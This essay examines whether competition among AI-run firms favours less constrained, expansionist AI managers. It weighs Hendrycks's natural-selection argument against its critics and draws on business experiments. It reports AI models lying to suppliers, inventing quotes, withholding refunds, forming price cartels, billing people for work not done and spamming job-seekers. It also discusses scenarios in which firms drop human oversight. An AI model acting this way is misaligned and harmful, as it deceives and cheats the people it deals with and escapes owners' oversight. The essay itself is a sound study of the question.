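# Whether competition among AI-run firms selects for less constrained, more expansionist AI managers

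## What the claim says and how to test it

An AI manager is an AI system that sets a firm's prices, spending, contracts or staffing without a person approving each decision. An AI-run firm is one where an AI manager makes most of the operating decisions, regardless of who owns the firm. A handful of these firms existed by late 2026, nearly all small and most of them experiments. According to one argument, competition will favour firms whose AI managers accept fewer restrictions, acquire resources more aggressively and defer less to people, so markets will fill with such managers even if nobody set out to build them. In the best-known version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes this process as natural selection.

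Suppose two firms sell replacement water filters online, each with $1 million in yearly sales and an AI manager. The loose firm's manager invents a cheaper rival offer when negotiating with a supplier, borrows to buy advertising and stock ahead of demand, and signs contracts without waiting for the owner. The restrained firm's manager follows a rule against lying to suppliers, pays for growth out of last year's earnings, and holds any contract above $5,000 until the owner has read it. The loose firm grows 12% in a year and the restrained firm 10%. If that gap lasts and appears across the industry, loosely managed firms will take a growing share of the market. But the gap may close or reverse if the supplier learns that the rival offer was invented and stops delivering, and the dispute is over which outcome is usual.

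### AI-run firms in late 2026

Companies announced AI chief executives before 2026, but the systems of 2026 make more of the decisions. The spirits maker Dictador gave the title to a humanoid robot named Mika, which only supported decisions while human executives still made the major ones, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve in charge of them. The fullest description is the company's own announcement of 9 November 2026, which advertises Steve as the world's first AI CEO. According to the announcement, a human owner sets the goals and makes the business-critical decisions. A rule-checking program reviews other actions by the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the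 owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. In the company's example, a refund of up to $30 goes out automatically and a larger one waits for the owner.

Skyfall also supplied the results. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. Skyfall presents the second business as a recovery after five years of falling revenue. Steve had run the first two for little more than two months, the figures are for revenue, not profit, and the results were not compared with those of a similar business under a human manager.

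Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has AI managers at its shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm. For the shop, Andon Market, it signed a three-year lease, gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It also deals with suppliers (Axios, 2026, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*). The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

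Accounts differ on how much these managers decide alone. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June that the lab's AI agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing staff schedules without anyone's prior approval. But an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote in September that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions. When Luna recommended its first dismissal, people at the lab had prompted the review, and they then carried out the recommendation. Most likely, routine orders go through unreviewed while decisions with legal weight pass through the lab, which is also the legal employer of the shop's staff.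 Andon Labs has an interest in claiming full autonomy because its business, according to its profile in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, is autonomous organisations without humans in the loop.

Neither the shop nor the café makes a profit. By September Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, with revenue far below the cost of running the model. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many days the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Their backer's money keeps both businesses open, so customers do not yet decide whether they survive. Petersson, who builds such firms, told Lichtenberg that the danger to established companies will come from firms with basically no humans in them. The results from his own shop and café do not yet support that forecast.

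### Three traits that vary separately

Talk of a "ruthless" AI manager runs together restrictions, expansion and deference, and a firm can have any one of these without the others.

A restriction is a rule the manager follows even when breaking it would earn more, such as never lying to a supplier or never billing for work that wasn't done. A manager that tells the truth only because it expects lying to drive away customers has no restriction in this sense, since it will lie if that expectation changes.

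An expansionist manager puts more money, credit or effort into growth and control of resources than a cautious manager would in the same position. It can do this honestly, for example by borrowing heavily, advertising widely and renting the best warehouse space.

Deference is the degree to which a manager waits for, asks for and obeys human decisions. Skyfall's refund limit shows that it can be a simple setting. Raising the limit from $30 to $300 would make Steve wait for its owner less often without changing its rules on honesty or its spending on growth. Asking and waiting slow a firm down, but the firm could remove most of the waiting without making the manager any less obedient, so the owner could still stop it.

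In a real-world test by Andon Labs, the traits did not occur together. On 30 November 2026, three AI models each launched five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, real bank accounts and real customers. The results list in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each model behaved during those 77 hours.

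| AI manager | Restrictions | Outlay per business | Deference | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf | $89 | 21 requests for human help | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Would not enter a false birth date | about $342 | Sent some tasks to a person | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Twice entered made-up birth dates; promised customers things it did not yet have | about $282 | Did tasks the others sent to a person | 1 | $256 |

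The outlays equal losses plus revenue and exclude the cost of running the models. Fable spent the most and still kept to a rule against false statements. Neon spent nearly as much, had no such rule and relied on people least. Astra finished first by doing almost nothing, and it applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

The most restrained manager lost the least and the loosest lost the most, which is weak evidence against the claim. Three days is a short time for advertising to pay back, and the models come from three different companies and differ in skill as well as in these traits. Andon Labs had also banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, so none of the three managers could be very loose.

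Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with far fewer instructions, in which seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and spammed them. But almost every model also spent most of the 72 hours idle in sleep loops it had set itself, one of them for over 40 hours straight, so having few restrictions did not make the models try steadily to expand. Together, the seven had no revenue and nearly $3,200 in costs.

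### How a trait spreads, and what does not count as selection

Market selection is a change in an industry's make-up that happens because some kinds of firm grow, survive or attract imitators more than others. It could work in three ways for the two filter sellers. First, the loose firm might undercut the restrained one until it runs out of cash and fails, which removes a restrained manager from the market. Second, both firms might survive, with the loose one growing faster, so that a rising share of all filters comes from a loosely managed firm. Third, without either firm failing, the restrained firm's owner might see her rival's results and copy it by loosening the settings on her own manager.

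Copying may matter more for AI managers than for human ones, because the owner of an AI-run firm can imitate a rival's management by changing an instruction, while other firms have usually had to hire, retrain and persuade people. Suppliers could make copying even easier. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, to other firms as a preview with a waiting list.

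An owner can choose a ruthless manager out of personal taste, without any pressure from competition. Skyfall's three businesses got an AI manager because Skyfall had investors' money and a plan. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reported that plan before the purchases, which was to buy a firm for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months. Skyfall could do this even if no rival had ever lost a sale to Steve. Such choices supply the variety that selection can work on, but selection happens only when the results affect which managers spread, because owners who chose one kind grow faster than the rest, outlast them or are imitated. A rough test is whether the trait would have spread just as far if it had earned nothing extra. If it would have, taste or fashion explains the spread.

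If firms use less constrained, more expansionist AI managers because their owners prefer them, persuading owners may be enough to change this. But if competition selects for such managers, a scrupulous owner who refuses to use one has to accept a smaller firm, and may eventually lose it.

Change inside a single firm can look like selection to an outside observer. Skyfall says Steve tries different versions of customer emails and keeps the instructions that produced the best-performing ones. The same process could, in principle, make a manager less constrained month by month, even without competitors. Skyfall also says the owner's rules limit what Steve may change, so in Steve's case the outcome depends on how well those rules are written.

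### The growth difference

In numbers, the claim is that the growth difference, *s*, is above zero. This is the yearly growth rate of loose firms minus that of restrained firms, after penalties, and it has four parts:

*s = r + x + o − c*

Every term is in percentage points of yearly growth. The gain from fewer restrictions is *r*, the gain from expansion is *x*, and the gain from less human oversight is *o*. The last term, *c*, is the less restrained firm's expected penalty minus the restrained firm's, since restrained firms are sometimes fined too. A firm's expected penalty is its chance of being caught multiplied by the total legal and commercial loss that follows.

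Suppose, with invented figures, that the loose filter seller gains 2 points of growth from the made-up rival offer and similar tricks, 3 from borrowing and advertising, and 1 from signing contracts faster. It also runs a 5% chance each year of exposure, which would cost it 80% of a year's sales in damages, lost suppliers and lost customers. Then *c* is 5% of 80, or 4 points, and *s* is 2 + 3 + 1 − 4 = 2, the gap between 12% and 10%. If the chance of exposure doubles, *c* becomes 8, *s* becomes −2, and the restrained firm grows faster. The sign of *s* can therefore depend on a probability that few firms know precisely.

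The measure is growth rather than profit, because profit paid out as dividends does not increase the firm's market share. Customers who leave after discovering a lie are counted in *c* and must not also reduce *r*. Any of the gains can be negative. Expansion that spends cash on useless advertising makes *x* negative, and cutting human review makes *o* negative if the reviewer catches expensive mistakes. *c* is an average, which describes an industry of many firms reasonably well, but in an industry of three a single lawsuit may determine the outcome.

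The traits also interact. For example, borrowed advertising money may earn more if the firm is allowed to lie in its advertisements. The gains still add up exactly to the full gap before penalties if they are measured in a fixed order. In that order, *r* is the gain from removing a restrained firm's restrictions, *x* is the further gain from then making the same firm expansionist, and *o* is the further gain from then cutting its oversight. Studies seldom follow this order, and most cover one trait alone, so a total combined from them is approximate.

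The best evidence for the claim would come from running the same AI model in the same market, changing a single trait, and waiting long enough for penalties to arrive. Simulations allow this control, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, simulates one year and counts only the final bank balance, so it would miss a lawsuit in the following year. Records from real industries could fill this gap if they showed that less constrained firms gained market share while owners' preferences stayed the same, and that other firms copied them only after the good results. It would count against the claim if *s* were zero or negative after penalties were included, or if restrained firms held their market share for years in open competition.

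Skill is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of restrictions. Firms will buy the AI manager that runs a business best, along with whatever restrictions its supplier has built in. Loose or restrained managers could therefore spread simply because the most capable model happened to be that way, even if *r* is zero.

The claim may also be partly true. If *x* is clearly positive while *r* and *o* are near zero, competition would favour AI managers that expand aggressively but still follow their rules and answer to their owners. These are not the managers the argument predicts, though they could raise other problems, such as market power.

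## The argument from natural selection, premise by premise

Whether the growth difference *s* is above zero is a matter for measurement, but one argument gives general reasons to expect that it usually will be. The fullest version comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He writes about AI agents of every kind, military ones included, and his worry is that humanity could lose control of its future. Narrowed to AI-run firms, the reasoning has seven premises:

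1. AI managers differ from one another in their goals, rules and skill.
2. New AI managers resemble earlier ones, because firms and AI developers copy and adjust what they already have.
3. Some kinds of AI manager spread faster than others.
4. Competition pushes firms to drop human checks on their AI managers and to give them open-ended tasks.
5. AI managers with weaker restrictions have more options, so they generally do better.
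6. AI managers that gather money, influence and control of resources do better still.
7. People choose the AI managers, but competition largely dictates what they choose.

If all seven premises hold, AI managers that deceive, seek power and follow few restrictions will end up running most firms, unless something outside the market stops them. In terms of the growth difference, premise 4 implies a positive gain from less oversight (*o*), premise 5 a positive gain from fewer restrictions (*r*), and premise 6 a positive gain from expansion (*x*).

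Hendrycks sums up the predicted traits as "selfishness", by which he means behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is broad, and his examples include an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers to improve efficiency and an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless. An AI manager could do both while keeping every promise to its suppliers and obeying its owner. Evidence that this kind of selfishness spreads would therefore not show that less constrained firms outgrow more constrained ones.

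### Lewontin's conditions

Premises 1 to 3 (variation, retention and differential fitness) are the Lewontin conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out as the requirements for natural selection. They don't refer to genes, so they can apply to ideas, web browsers or firms.

AI managers vary, as the three models in Andon Labs' test of online businesses did. The retention condition is also easy to meet, because Hendrycks requires only that each version resemble the one before, and copying instructions from one version to the next is enough.

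However, the owner writes only some of the manager's restrictions into its instructions, and the AI developer trains others into the model. When other firms copy a growing firm, they copy its instructions. The trained-in restrictions change when the developer releases a new model, and they change for all its customers at once, regardless of whether firms with looser or tighter restrictions had been growing faster. Retention is therefore strong for an instruction such as a refund limit and weaker for a model's built-in refusal to lie.

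The argument depends most on the condition of differential fitness. Hendrycks states it more exactly in an appendix, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Individuals with more of a given trait must leave more copies, partly because of that trait. The Price equation expresses the same relation mathematically. The condition therefore has to hold for each trait separately. Hendrycks supports it partly by pointing out that more accurate, efficient or adaptable agents will spread. That is hard to dispute, but it establishes selection only for those traits, and doesn't show whether firms with lying managers outgrow firms with honest ones. Lewontin's conditions don't settle that question either, because they guarantee only that selection happens, not which traits it favors.

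An experiment shows how much the direction of selection can vary. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI agents do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents were charged 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent and gave it a reworded copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

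Averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where text cost money. In the latter market, the average answer also shrank from 309 tokens to 160. In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across runs to be statistically significant. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid, so they could not have planned these changes.

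Wrong answers spread in the second market as a side effect of selection for short ones, because an agent that writes less also works out fewer steps. Competition could strengthen or weaken an AI manager's restrictions in the same way. If honest managers also tend to be careful, customers who pay for careful work will unintentionally favor honesty. If checking every action against a rule takes time and computing, customers who pay for speed and low prices will favor managers with fewer rules. The experiment cannot show which is more likely, since no agent had an opportunity to cheat. Its selection was also far harsher than in most industries. At the start, the average agent in either market was losing over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

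### Three accounts of how firms give up control

Hendrycks describes firms removing human checks gradually. At first, people review what the AI produces. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, the firm drops the review to save time. It then starts giving the AI vaguer tasks. For example, if the AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, the firm finds it quicker to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs more resources and authority to carry out open-ended tasks, so the firm may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose ground to competitors that adopt them.

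Much of this story is about earned trust rather than competition. A monopoly would also stop paying reviewers who never find anything. The process favours managers whose work gives reviewers nothing to correct, which may include both honest managers and those that hide their misconduct best. Hendrycks's historical evidence is the shift in AI development from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that even their makers do not fully understand. AI developers did trade transparency for performance, but that does not show that a filter seller who reads her contracts before signing will lose customers to one who doesn't.

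Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had already imagined an economy full of such firms. In his story, software companies sell a "management assistant" that proves able to manage staff directly. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated ones close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. Soon they trade mainly with one another in materials, construction, property and utilities, forming a network Critch calls the production web. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks adapting instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same. Critch argues that competitive pressure keeps the process moving toward the same outcome no matter which firm or which AI takes each step.

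In Hendrycks's account, a slow manager loses to a faster rival. In the production web, AI-run firms are also one another's customers and suppliers, and they may drop a manager that cannot keep up with their deals. The gain from less oversight would then depend on how many other firms have already cut theirs. Signing a contract in one second is worth little if the supplier's office replies the next day, but a great deal if the supplier's AI manager replies at once and offers the stock to someone else a minute later. A measurement of *o* taken in 2026, when AI-run firms deal almost entirely with people, could therefore be too low for a later market.

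In Critch's scenario, countries also compete. Those with looser rules attract automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or decline in importance. Expected penalties would then shrink as less constrained firms spread, so *c* could not be treated as fixed.

The story's weak point is its assumption about efficiency. In a review posted beneath it, a reviewer later objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The story also depends on owners losing control of their firms, since an owner who wants dividends has no reason to keep a manager that reinvests everything forever. Perhaps each board would cut its meetings with the AI manager because rival boards had cut theirs, and would notice the manager's drift too late. But the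 outcome would then depend on how much a firm loses by holding those meetings, and the story gives no estimate of this.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the claim about oversight most directly in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand substantial control to AI systems, and possibly unable to compete. Besides speed, they point out that a firm can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. They add that employers of people must meet wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and that few such requirements apply to AI labour.

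They add that firms stop investing in human skills once they expect to automate a task. This could make a loss of human oversight hard to undo. If nobody at the filter company knows what a good supply contract looks like, the owner can still sign each one, but her approval is a formality. She would have to hire and train someone before contracts could get a real review again.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans can gradually lose influence even if no AI manager breaks rules and every AI follows its instructions exactly, because the instructions serve profit and profit comes to depend less on human workers and customers. They also argue that companies can spend their profits on lobbying to reduce their own penalties, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Taken alone, their account predicts AI managers that show little deference but could be perfectly honest.

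None of the three accounts measures what human oversight costs a firm. They are forecasts about AI managers more capable than those of 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters for oversight because a human reviewer adds expense without benefit only if the AI manager improves until the reviewer no longer catches any mistakes.

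### When more options make a firm worse off

The fifth premise specifically concerns dishonest managers. Hendrycks compares a firm that tells its AI "don't break the law" with a less responsible one that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI may seldom break the law, but it will when it can do so profitably and undetected, and in those cases it outcompetes an AI that never does. In his business example, a company that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses on principle.

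There is a sound piece of decision theory behind this. Let *A* be the set of actions open to a restrained manager and *B* the larger set open to a loose one, containing everything in *A* and some forbidden actions too. If *u* is the profit from an action, then

*max u over B ≥ max u over A*

because the loose manager can always do whatever the restrained one would have done. The inequality holds for a lone decision-maker who knows the profit of every action. It depends on two assumptions: that the profit from an action stays the same when the manager gains further options, and that the manager judges profits correctly.

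The first assumption fails in a small trust game. A supplier decides whether to ship filters to a firm on credit or demand cash in advance. Credit lets the firm carry more stock and sell more. But once the filters have arrived, the firm could claim they were faulty and refuse to pay. The payoffs, invented for the example, are in thousands of dollars.

| Supplier | Firm | Firm earns | Supplier earns |
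|---|---|---|---|
| Demands cash | Buys a small order | 4 | 4 |
| Ships on credit | Pays in full | 10 | 8 |
| Ships on credit | Invents a fault and does not pay | 15 | −5 |

Suppose the supplier knows what kind of manager it is dealing with. The restrained manager cannot invent a fault, so the supplier ships on credit and earns 8 instead of 4, while the firm earns 10. The loose manager would invent a fault to earn 15 instead of 10. The supplier expects this, so it demands cash, and the loose firm earns 4. A promise to pay would not help, because breaking it would still be profitable once the filters were in the warehouse. Having the extra option of inventing a fault therefore leaves the loose firm with 6 less than the restrained firm.

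If the supplier cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, it will ship on credit as long as its average return is at least the 4 it gets from a cash sale. If a share *p* of firms are restrained, that requires 8*p* − 5(1 − *p*) ≥ 4, or *p* of at least about 69%. As long as loose firms make up less than about 31% of the market, they get credit along with everyone else and earn 15, compared with the restrained firms' 10. Above that share, suppliers demand cash from everybody and both kinds earn 4, so loose firms lose their advantage.

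In a more realistic case between these, suppliers sometimes learn a firm's type before shipping. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and suppose honest firms are common enough for an uninformed supplier to give credit. A loose firm then earns 4*q* + 15(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 10 once *q* exceeds about 45%. The sign of *r* in this market depends on how well suppliers can inspect an AI manager's rules. Inspection could be easier than with a human manager because the instructions are written down, but the owner can rewrite them the day after the supplier reads them.

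Repeated business also narrows the gap. A loose manager that expects to keep buying from the same supplier gains 5 by cheating once and loses 6 on every later order, so it has good reason to pay. It then behaves like the restrained manager and earns the same. Hendrycks accepts that repeated dealings and reputation can make even selfish agents cooperate, but he doubts that this will protect people once AIs are so capable that people have nothing to offer them. A filter seller that still needs to buy filters is far from that point, and two AI-run firms that need each other's goods would have the same reason to cooperate.

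The second assumption fails when the manager misjudges its chance of being caught. Suppose a trick earns $20,000 and exposure costs $400,000, so the trick breaks even at a 5% chance of exposure. A manager that believes the chance is 3% expects to gain $8,000. If the true chance is 8%, it loses $12,000 on average each time, while a manager with a rule against such tricks loses nothing.

These errors need not cancel out, even for a manager whose estimates are right on average. Suppose there are ten tricks, each with a true exposure risk of 6% and an average loss of $4,000. The manager estimates the risk at 4% for five of them, which therefore look profitable, and at 8% for the other five, which look too risky. It carries out only the first five and loses $20,000 in expectation. A manager that picks whichever forbidden actions look best will tend to pick those whose risks it has underestimated.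 More capable AI managers should make smaller errors of this kind, so the objection may weaken with time. Greater capability would not by itself remove the problem in the trust game, where the supplier withholds credit because it expects the manager to choose well for itself.

Loose firms face a further risk when many of them use the same AI manager. In the earlier example, the loose filter seller's 12% growth is a weighted average of 16% growth in a year without exposure and a 64% fall in a year with it. If firms are exposed one at a time, loose firms as a group grow at about 12%. But if they all run the same model and use the same tricks, one investigation can expose them all in the same year. Their combined sales then fall by 64%, and recovery takes about seven good years. Over the long run, the group grows at roughly 9.4% a year, and the restrained firms, growing at 10%, overtake it.

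*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a formal model in which growth over many periods determines which behaviour survives, so an occasional bad state matters more than a good average. In this model, an agent that always pursues its assigned task, whatever the rules of conduct, dies out the first time its environment rewards following those rules instead.

The options premise is therefore most likely to hold where deals are one-off, partners cannot learn about the manager, and the chance of being caught is easy to judge. Hendrycks's examples have these features built in, since the rule-breaker is never caught.

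### The breeding objection

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI is in a similar position, because people decide which systems to develop, release and keep, so the traits that spread will be the ones those people want. They object that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding when he argues that it will occur, but then predicts results that follow only from blind selection in the wild.

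They apply this to markets as well. Although airlines competed hard, flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also grown safer. Boudry and Friederich credit consumer preferences, regulation and liability, in effect arguing that a large enough *c* can reverse the effect of the other terms.

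*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes AI submissive, and that the real danger is AI flattering its users rather than trying to dominate them.

For AI-run firms, the objection is much stronger against some of the predicted traits than others. An owner wants a manager that obeys her, so breeding should favour deference, at least when it has little downside. She has less reason to want a manager that is scrupulous with her suppliers. Breeders deliberately produced guard dogs that obey their owners and are fierce to strangers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, using fighting dogs as their example, and warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An owner may also breed for expansion, since she often buys a manager to make the firm grow.

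Hendrycks replies in his appendix that breeders face competition too. Developers and firms choose what keeps them competitive, and if one of them selects against selfish traits and loses some performance, another can sell or use the more selfish version. The manager that earns more therefore spreads even if an owner would prefer an honest one. Suppose the owner of the restrained filter firm has that preference but mostly sees monthly results. If a manager that lies to suppliers produces better results and she never hears about the lies, she will keep it and believe she chose it for its skill. If she does hear about them and dismisses it, a rival with fewer scruples may hire the same model and take some of her customers.

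This is a good answer to the idea that human choice alone will keep AI managers honest. It also fits the simulated market in which accuracy collapsed although no one had chosen wrong answers. But it shows only that people choosing AI managers under competition select for profit. Whether looser constraints raise profit is still in dispute, and airlines profited from safety because passengers read about crashes and airlines paid for them. A supplier may never find out that a rival offer was invented, so the airlines' safety record is a poor guide to how often lies in a negotiation are punished.

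Another of Boudry and Friederich's arguments is weaker when applied to firms. They note that companies constantly borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lines of descent and makes the process look less like Darwinian evolution. That may matter to a biologist, but when firms borrow a management style because it has succeeded elsewhere, the borrowing is itself market selection.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), which restates their case, Boudry says Darwinian selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in biology. The two sides still disagree about how closely a competitive market, in which owners choose the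 managers, resembles such uncontrolled copying and competition.

### The premises that need evidence

The premises of variation and retention need little more support, at least for the settings that owners control. Differential fitness has to be shown separately for each trait, which leaves four questions to answer.

The useful figures on oversight are how many deals firms lose while an AI manager waits for approval and how much the mistakes that reviewers catch would have cost. Both figures should come from firms that sell similar things. It would also help to know whether firms lose more deals when their trading partners automate.

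Evidence on whether restrictions put AI managers at a competitive disadvantage has to include the losses from lying as well as the profits. Partners withhold credit and contracts from managers they do not trust, and managers sometimes get caught in lies they expected to get away with. A study that counts only undetected cheating assumes from the start that lying is profitable.

The premise about gathering resources has had the least scrutiny. Hendrycks argues that an agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals, but he concedes in his appendix that an agent that hoards power may reduce its own chances of spreading. For a firm, the question is whether money invested in growth returns more than it costs, including the cost of borrowing.

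The premise about human choice depends on what owners look at when they pick, keep or copy an AI manager. If they see only the bank balance, they will select for whatever raises it. If owners, insurers or customers can also see how the manager earned the money, restrictions may recoup their cost.

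## Do fewer restrictions earn more?

Most of the evidence on *r*, the gain from fewer restrictions, comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which Andon Labs has had more than sixty AI models run the same small business. Some of those models dealt honestly and others cheated suppliers, customers and each other. Because the models also differ hugely in skill, their rankings alone don't measure *r*. But the rankings and some of the detail behind them can put an upper limit on how much particular kinds of cheating could be worth.

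### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs gives each model $500 to run a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test is far longer than the 77 hours Andon Labs gave its fifteen real online businesses.

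Some wholesalers in the simulation quote absurd prices or try to change the terms of a deal. Honest wholesalers still bargain hard, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may write at any time to demand a refund.

Under its instructions, the model's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance". Its score depends "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year", so unrealised profits don't count. A lie or an unpaid refund therefore affects the score only if it gains or loses the business money within that year. The owner of a real shop might write much the same instruction, but she would still own the shop after the year ended, so later effects on the business would matter to her too.

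In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location, and each tries to increase its own balance. They can email, trade with and pay one another. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the models in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they saw only human names.

Misconduct carries little risk in either version. Only rivals reliably retaliate, and they do so by cutting their prices. The July competitors could report one another to "management", but management only ever replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it. It never intervened, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not a machine's record on refunds. It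 also describes several ways for suppliers to cheat a model, but none for them to catch it lying.

The simulation does not punish lying, so it favours less constrained managers. This is less of a problem for estimating *r* than it seems, because *r* is the gain before penalties. If a manager can beat its rivals here without lying, that is stronger evidence against a large *r* than the same result would be in a market that punished liars.

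### The results in order

The table covers models for which Andon Labs has published both a balance and some account of their conduct. Claude models come from Anthropic, GPT models from OpenAI and Grok models from xAI.

| AI model | Average balance alone | Arena result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organised a cartel | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
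| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7 | Quoted true prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Second, about $7,000 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | First, about $7,400 | Paid refunds, tricked rivals |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None published | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | First, $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Third, $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
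| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Second, $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

The reports of misconduct began with Opus 4.6. Playing alone, it averaged just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. It won a 40% price cut by telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had bought from that supplier's competitors, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and put the saving at hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it proposed that its rivals all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept quiet about its cheap ones, Inc. reported.

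In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as its predecessor had. This result counts against the claim that fewer restrictions earn more, which the league table had seemed to support well until then. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) relays a post about the win by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in publicising it. But Andon Labs later confirmed the important part, that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

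In May, Opus 4.8 behaved much better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) records no instance of the lying or power-seeking seen in earlier models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, and in one case raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In the Arena, it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

Fable 5, tested in June, went back to deceiving suppliers but still earned much less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion in those five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Those runs were separate from the Arena, so the nine cartels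 can't be counted as nine losses, but they show that a model that came last where balances were compared had a strong tendency to form cartels.

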